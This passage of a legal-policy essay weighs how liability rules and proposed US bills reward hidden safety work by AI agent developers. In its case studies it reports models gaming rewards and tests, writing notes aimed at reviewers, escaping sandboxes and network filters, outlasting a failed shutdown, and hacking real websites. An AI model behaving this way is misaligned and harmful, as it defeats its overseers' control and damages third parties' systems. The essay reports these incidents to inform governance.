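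Among agent makers in general, custom requires much less. Few of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues compared had their own system cards or published internal safety results. The maker of the database agent would therefore look careful compared with most of those agents' makers, but perhaps careless compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. Under negligence, much could depend on which companies the court compared it with.

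### Repairs that nobody outside could see

Some of the clearest examples of safety work beyond published custom come from Anthropic in early 2026. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats.

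In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring systems on which it trains models) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an experiment on what such repairs prevent, in which researchers trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated test system, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

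The experiment is good evidence that this kind of hidden precaution matters, although deliberate training on faulty environments probably exaggerates the effect. It would have been very hard for a plaintiff to know that the repairs were needed, and even harder to prove that a careful company would have frozen its environments for a month.

Expected liability is therefore a weak explanation for the repairs. Customer demand is a stronger one, because programmers don't want to pay for a model that cheats on their tests. Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 3.7 with this tendency, which it detected only late in training. The company also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, work that protects its trade secrets as well as the public.

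Anthropic's decision to publish the post is harder to explain commercially. The post appeared on August 31, a month after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, so it had reason to show that it had been careful. But Anthropic also admitted in the post that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, and that it suspected such failures had contributed to the incidents. These admissions would help a plaintiff, and a company concerned only with damages would probably have left them out. Staff conviction, or a wish to be trusted by regulators, seems a more likely motive.

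### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in a network filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and planned to resume once it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. The company also planned to replace the affected model's training run with a new one.

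Many of the controls that followed are easy to verify. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. A court could compare those 35 seconds with the two and a half hours in September.

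Other parts of the response are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Outsiders can't tell how many weaknesses a longer search would have found, and they would have even more trouble judging the alignment improvements OpenAI planned for the fresh training run.

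Liability may have played some part here. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, a second escape that harmed another company would have looked careless to almost any court, because OpenAI clearly knew of the danger. Negligence liability can give companies a reason to avoid repeating a known failure, but it gives them much less reason to anticipate the first one.

OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation and a series of embarrassing disclosures, and it announced the pause only hours after the latest one. Its own framework added to the pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which announced an earlier slowdown in August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the company's next model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had promised safeguards at that threshold, so carrying on unchanged would have damaged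 its credibility.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the response was expensive, with safety monitoring adding 20 percent to the computing needed during development, and that OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive sacrifice and wants developers to adopt common rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to impose security requirements on the whole industry. This request is consistent with sincere concern about safety, but also with wanting rivals to pay for precautions that OpenAI has already paid for.

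### Anthropic's October report

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it submitted a sensitive form or bypassed a restriction on data. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

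Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, which might have discovered the actions themselves. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, so it could hardly have kept the actions secret. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that a new federal task force responded by warning companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. The warning came too late to have caused the disclosure, but Anthropic could have foreseen official anger. The prospect of paying damages probably mattered less, since actions with minimal impact leave little to sue for.

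Custom on internet access changed quickly that autumn. When Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, live internet access was still standard in the institute's hacking tests, but it no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to keep those models offline by default. OpenAI then moved its own training offline. A developer whose model escaped through an open connection could have appealed to custom in July, but would struggle to do so now.

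Cutting off internet access during tests is a visible precaution, but it may make the tests less informative. An agent that behaves well on copies of websites may still misbehave on real ones, and the October report relied on behaviour that Anthropic had seen on real sites. If companies give up realistic tests without a good substitute, they may reduce accidents during testing but miss faults that later harm customers.

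Anthropic also did research that would be harder to require by law. In July, it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, but the search missed some relevant transcripts, including a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A court might well have accepted the first search as thorough.

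In propensity research for the same assessment, researchers altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems under attack were real. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The company published the transcript so that others could study it. A negligence court might expect a company to do some investigation after an incident, but probably not to run this experiment or publish the transcript.

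### The delayed training run

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted this precaution, which was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

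Under Weil's prediction, no court would require this. The decision is whether to build a more capable model yet, which is like the SUV driver's decision whether to make the trip. Strict liability could reward a delay that made later accidents rarer, but the maker would benefit only after release. Anthropic also has its own reasons to prevent theft, because a stolen model would help its competitors.

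Amodei gives a different explanation for such choices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but he gives no figures. If he is right, competition for staff can reward even hidden precautions, because a researcher who changes jobs knows how carefully a former employer worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a practice simply to show that they would fit in.

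In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei supports both regulating AI companies and holding them liable when they fail to take reasonable care. He adds that complying with regulation should not excuse a company from liability. He does not ask for strict liability. Under a negligence rule like this, safety work beyond reasonable care would depend on the other motives he describes.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities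 by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the model will be if Anthropic uses the six weeks well.

### What the companies' own accounts leave out

These cases show that companies do some safety work that neither custom nor a likely court judgment requires. The basic model predicts that a careful company under negligence will spend nothing on hidden precautions, and that prediction is too strong once reputation, customers and staff matter. But the cases can't show whether the companies do enough, or how much more they would do under strict liability. OpenAI and Anthropic operate under much the same unsettled law, and Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be.

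Liability may have influenced companies even without precedents, because they may be preparing for rules they expect courts to adopt. This is especially plausible since senior figures in the Trump administration favour using existing liability law to make AI safer. A decision can also have several motives, as when a pause that reassures employees may also reduce the risk of a lawsuit and please a regulator.

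The record is also selective. Transluce, an outside assessor, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when TechSpot wrote about it. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September. Victims or witnesses may eventually disclose incidents like these. When a company cancels a propensity study to save money, there are no victims or witnesses to disclose it, and the company has little reason to announce it.

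## Proposed laws and doctrines, judged by their effect on hidden precautions

Without new legislation, American courts will judge most agent accidents by negligence, or by a product liability test close to it. Legislators, campaigners and scholars have proposed many alternatives. For hidden precautions, the questions that matter most are whether a rule makes a company pay for harm that unseen safety work would have prevented, and whether looking for new failure modes leaves a company better or worse off. None of the federal proposals below had become law by early December 2026, and bills pending in Congress will lapse when its term ends in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

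### The White House and existing law

The Trump administration wants to rely on the law as it stands. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his words describe strict liability. But existing law mostly holds companies liable only if they were careless, so leaving it unchanged keeps the incentives of a negligence rule. Eastland reports that President Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand.

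On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that included "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Trump called them "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce them in court, though a plaintiff could cite a commitment that a company had broken. The next day Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that existing tort law could support claims over AI, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

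### Strict liability for catastrophes

The most detailed strict liability text is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures that the nonprofit published in July 2026. It declares the development and release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) abnormally dangerous. The developer would pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. Harm is catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

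- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Above these thresholds, the Act would reward both hidden precautions and research into unknown faults. A court would not have to judge the developer's testing, and the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The Act therefore has no equivalent of Europe's development risk defence. The main argument about evidence in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is that victims cannot prove carelessness when developers make their safety choices in private. The Act would also void any contract that makes a customer reimburse the developer for damages. Such a contract would otherwise remove the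 developer's reason to protect third parties.

The $100 million database accident would fall far below the thresholds, and courts might not even count lost records as property. The Act leaves such accidents to existing law, and this weakens the incentive to test even when testing would also prevent catastrophes. Suppose deep testing lowers the annual probability of a $100 million accident by 4 percentage points, as before, and that of a $2 billion accident by 0.05 points. It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, but the developer would be strictly liable under the Act for only $1 million of that. Testing costs $2 million, so liability under the Act alone would not justify the expense to the developer.

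Losses from repeated accidents could be added together to meet the threshold. If a fault in one model caused eleven property losses of $100 million each within a year, the model's developer would probably be strictly liable for all of them. Developers would so have some reason to look for faults that many agents share. A company that only builds an agent on another developer's model would owe nothing under the Act.

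The largest accidents are also the most likely to exceed a developer's assets, and the Act requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment may also take bigger risks while the case is pending, hoping to earn enough to survive it. Joint liability would help victims if a solvent developer had also contributed to the model, but it would not restore the insolvent developer's incentive to take precautions.

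The rule for openly released models is narrower, and the developer pays only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. This makes the developer's knowledge relevant again. A study that uncovered a danger could make an otherwise unforeseeable catastrophe foreseeable, so a developer determined to publish its model might prefer not to commission one.

### Strict liability for ordinary agent accidents

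Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act could help the clinics more. Third parties could more easily sue developers whose agents harm them, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan released the draft on October 7, the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

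The maker's precautions would depend largely on which losses the final text covered. If the clinics could recover for both lost data and lost fees, the maker would have the same full incentive to test as under strict liability in the basic model. If they could recover only 45 percent of their losses, the maker would install the confirmation step but would not test deeply.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The first aim addresses a gap he described to Bloomberg, where an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc). The main American hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent. The remedy in Weil's earlier essay was to treat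 frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. That rule would reward hidden precautions in smaller accidents too, since it does not depend on the ARCH Act's thresholds.

### Defective products

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a design claim can rest on the availability of a reasonable alternative design.

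Such a claim can reward hidden testing indirectly, because it depends on whether a safer product was possible, not on how hard the maker looked for one. The clinics' expert might show that retraining would have removed the fault at a reasonable cost. If experts could show this for 60 percent of the harm that deep testing prevents, testing would save the maker $2.4 million and cost $2 million. At 40 percent, it would save only $1.6 million, and the maker would not test. The percentage is likely to be low for faults that are hard to reproduce or that courts consider unforeseeable.

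The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This could discourage research into agents already in use. A maker may prefer not to run a study that would let past victims trace their losses to its agent, as in the example of the backup fault.

If a developer is insolvent, the bill would let victims instead sue the business that deployed the developer's system. That business would then have a reason to buy from a developer with enough money or insurance to pay claims. This might keep some judgment-proof developers out of the market, but it would not give those that remained a reason to test.

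The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to the ARCH Act, would ask courts to examine directly whether testing was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence", and whether the testers had enough time and access to find foreseeable failures. Following the state of the art would not by itself defeat a claim, and neither would a control that people cannot realistically use, such as a confirmation prompt that appears too often for anyone to read.

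These factors list what a court should consider but not how much testing is enough. The record-keeping rule is more likely to change behaviour. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. A court could draw an adverse inference from any that were missing, so a developer could no longer gain by destroying a bad result. The rule might also count against a developer that had skipped one of the kinds of test listed in the Act. It would do little to encourage research into failure modes nobody had thought of, because no one would expect a record of that research.

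Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a third approach, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. This duty is close to negligence and would leave the same hidden precautions unrewarded.

### A bill on hacking by agents

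Around the beginning of October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reports that Hawley had said beforehand that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes the developer's obligation as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

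The difference matters for research because recklessness usually means disregarding a known risk, so a developer that had measured its agent's tendency to hack would be more exposed to liability than one that had not. A requirement of reasonable limits depends less on what the developer knew. An expert could check some limits after an incident by giving the same model similar tasks, but this would mainly reward precautions that were already verifiable. The bill would probably not help the clinics, because the database agent had permission to change the records it deleted.

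### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove. Many states already let a plaintiff use a product's obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect. Negligence law has a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan would extend this reasoning to egregious behaviour by AI models. He thinks this would ease a shortage of expert witnesses, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access.

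The doctrine would allow a jury to find the maker negligent but would not oblige it to, so its effect on hidden testing depends on how often juries do so. Suppose sudden deletions account for three quarters of the harm that deep testing prevents, and slow corruption, which the doctrine might not cover, accounts for the rest. If a careful maker is held liable for 60 percent of the sudden deletions and 10 percent of the slow corruption, it bears 47.5 percent of the harm and does not test. If juries instead hold it liable for 70 percent of the sudden deletions, it bears 55 percent of the harm and does test.

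Victims who prove carelessness still recover nothing if the law does not recognise their loss. Ramakrishnan therefore also proposes that developers have a duty to guard against agents doing what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, even when the victim loses only money. In one of his examples, a model repeatedly enters someone's database and the owner has to pay for an investigation. A person who did this might break the hacking statute, but tort law gives the owner no remedy. He argues that the duty would be fair because developers made these agents and many have promised governments to guard against such behaviour.

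The two changes would reinforce each other. Suppose that courts now hold careful makers liable for 30 percent of accidents and that victims recover 60 percent of their losses.

| Change | Accidents for which careful makers are liable | Losses that victims recover | Share of harm the maker bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Malfunction doctrine alone | 65% | 60% | 39% |
| Wider duty alone | 30% | 85% | 26% |
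| Both | 65% | 85% | 55% |

Only the combination passes the 50 percent threshold at which deep testing becomes worthwhile. But the wider duty may not cover the clinics, because an agent that deletes records by mistake does not closely resemble a criminal.

A stronger version would shift the burden of proof to the developer. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a rule that would presume the developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. To avoid liability, the developer would have to show that it had met the applicable standards or, if none existed, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards.

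This rewards testing only if courts can recognise good evidence of it. Suppose a maker with the confirmation step loses 80 percent of cases if it has no testing records and 30 percent if it has extensive ones. Deep testing lowers its expected cost from $5.8 million to $3.6 million. But if the maker could spend $200,000 on tests that prevented nothing and produced equally impressive records, its expected cost would be $3 million. It would choose deep testing over those tests only if courts held makers with extensive records liable in more than 45 percent of cases.

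### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are already law. Ramakrishnan explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and the RAISE Act requires written safety protocols against "critical harm". Both cover some actions that a model takes without meaningful human oversight and that would be crimes if a person did them, but probably not accidental deletions of dental records. A published procedure lets a court compare a company's conduct with its promises, but does not show how carefully researchers followed up a strange result.

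Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, licensed outside organisations would audit large developers twice a year, assess whether their risk management was adequate and refer violations to attorneys general, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*. An Illinois bill awaiting the governor's signature when they wrote also required outside audits. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers doubted the federal draft would get out of committee.

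Audits can give the maker a financial reason to take a hidden precaution even if no accident occurs. If each of two yearly audits had a 20 percent chance of detecting shallow testing, at least one would detect it 36 percent of the time. A penalty of about $5.6 million would then be enough to get the maker to spend $2 million on deep testing. If each audit had only a 5 percent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. But the audits would concern catastrophic risks, so they might improve the clinics' safety only incidentally.

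The draft would also protect employees who report violations of federal law on AI. This matters for hidden precautions because a colleague may be the only witness when a researcher reruns a failed test until it passes. But the colleague would be protected only if the researcher's conduct broke federal law, and careless research often would not.

Audit duties could also affect liability. The draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years, but not laws of general application. A court might let ordinary negligence claims proceed but strike down a state's version of the ARCH Act, which applies specifically to frontier development. The incentive to take hidden precautions could then depend almost entirely on how good the auditors are.

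### Penalties for not looking

Disclosure laws can punish a company for hiding a finding, but not for failing to investigate in the first place. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer wrongfully injures someone without having hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors could also be personally liable.

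Penalties for not looking work only under a liability rule that can hold companies liable for faults they didn't know about. For the backup fault, doing nothing leaves $6 million of expected harm, and studying the agent first costs $2.6 million on average, including any retraining. If victims would win 30 percent of the time, doing nothing costs the maker only $1.8 million, so it does not study. Increasing damages by half would raise that to $2.7 million, just enough to make the study worthwhile. But if courts judged the maker only by what it knew, victims would never win, and no increase in damages would lead the maker to study.

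Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties for omitting a concrete precaution that a comparable developer already uses, if the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe. Companies would then have to keep up with their most careful rival, which is a higher standard than ordinary custom. But a plaintiff would have to identify the precaution, so the penalty would work better for monitors than for careful research.

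He doubts that changes to liability can fully overcome companies' reasons not to investigate. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he now considers it urgent because dangerous capabilities are emerging.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

Haykel examines two proposals from 2025 that would reduce liability for companies that accept outside scrutiny. California's SB 813 would give developers certified by a private auditor a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their systems, provided the developers publish documentation that includes known failure modes. The RISE Act text on congress.wiki preserves claims for fraud and "knowing misrepresentation", so a company is again safer if it does not know that what it publishes is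 false.

Certification can encourage hidden precautions only if the auditor requires them and companies still want the certificate. Suppose certification costs $500,000 and gives complete immunity. A rigorous auditor requires both the confirmation step and deep testing, so a certified maker spends $3.5 million. Under negligence, if courts hold careful makers liable after a quarter of accidents, the maker would pay only $2.5 million without a certificate, so it would not seek one. Under strict liability, it would pay $5 million without a certificate, so it would apply. Immunity is therefore a better incentive for good testing where liability is already strong.

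A lax auditor would reverse this benefit. If the auditor required only the confirmation step, certification would cost the maker $1.5 million in total. The maker would apply under either rule, and under strict liability it would skip the deep testing it would otherwise do. Haykel warns that private auditors might compete for clients by being lenient, that their methods could become obsolete within months, and that California's attorney general might lack the expertise to notice.

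He also considers partial immunity. A cap on damages would preserve some deterrence, but in the example, a $30 million cap would leave the maker paying for less than a third of the harm, which is not enough to make it test. Immunity only from customers' claims would be better for the clinics, because the maker would still owe them full damages.

Haykel's third option is a fund that compensates victims without a finding of fault. The clinics would get money sooner. But if every maker paid the same contribution, none would save money by testing, and setting contributions by risk is difficult when little is known about how often agents cause harm.

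### Dean Ball's objections to wider liability

The policy writer Dean Ball opposes a large expansion of tort liability. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that important innovations, such as COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches, often had legal protection, and that software has flourished partly because its makers are hard to sue. These examples don't show what would have happened without the protection, and the studies of medical device patents described earlier give mixed evidence.

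He also complains that tort awards are arbitrary. This is a good reason to worry about fairness and small companies, but it reduces the incentive to test by less than one might expect, because if awards are right on average, a maker that prevents an accident still saves the average award. His doubt about catastrophes is a more serious objection to the ARCH Act. He thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, so liability alone does little to prevent them.

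Ball considers the status quo the riskiest course for AI companies because courts could extend liability at any time. One of his compromises would protect companies that follow best practices set by the industry or a standards body. Courts would then have a clear standard, but a company would gain nothing in court from safety work beyond it.

His more novel idea is to have AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between an agent's maker and its business customers, with a shield against tort claims. A customer's AI might examine a maker's testing more closely than a court could. The contracts could include compensation for injured third parties, but the clinics would not take part in the negotiation, so lawmakers would have to set the compensation high enough to give the maker a reason to test on the clinics' behalf.

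### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does it pay for hidden precautions? | Does it reward looking for new failure modes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as the White House prefers | In force | Only where courts often hold careful companies liable | Often not, especially if courts judge companies by what they knew |
| ARCH Act | Model state bill | Yes, above its thresholds and up to what the developer can pay | Yes, but less clearly for open models |
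| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if victims can recover most of their losses | Yes, on the same condition |
| Weil's strict liability for frontier AI | Scholarly proposal | Yes, up to what the developer can pay | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Partly, where experts can show a safer design | Partly, but it discourages research into past harm |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model state bill | Partly, through testing factors and records | Mainly for the kinds of test it lists |
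| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill | Very little, and only for hacking | Could punish it if liability depends on recklessness |
| Malfunction doctrine | Scholarly proposal | Yes, if the maker ends up bearing enough of the harm | Yes, on the same condition |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Enacted | Very little | Partly, for catastrophic risks |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if auditors can recognise shallow work | Only if auditors demand it |
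| Extra damages for failing to investigate | Scholarly proposal | Partly, by paying for outside investigation | Yes, if victims can win in the first place |
| Immunity for certified companies (SB 813) | California bill from 2025 | Only for what the auditor requires | Not beyond the audit |
| Immunity for professional use (RISE Act) | Senate bill | No | No, because companies need disclose only what they know |
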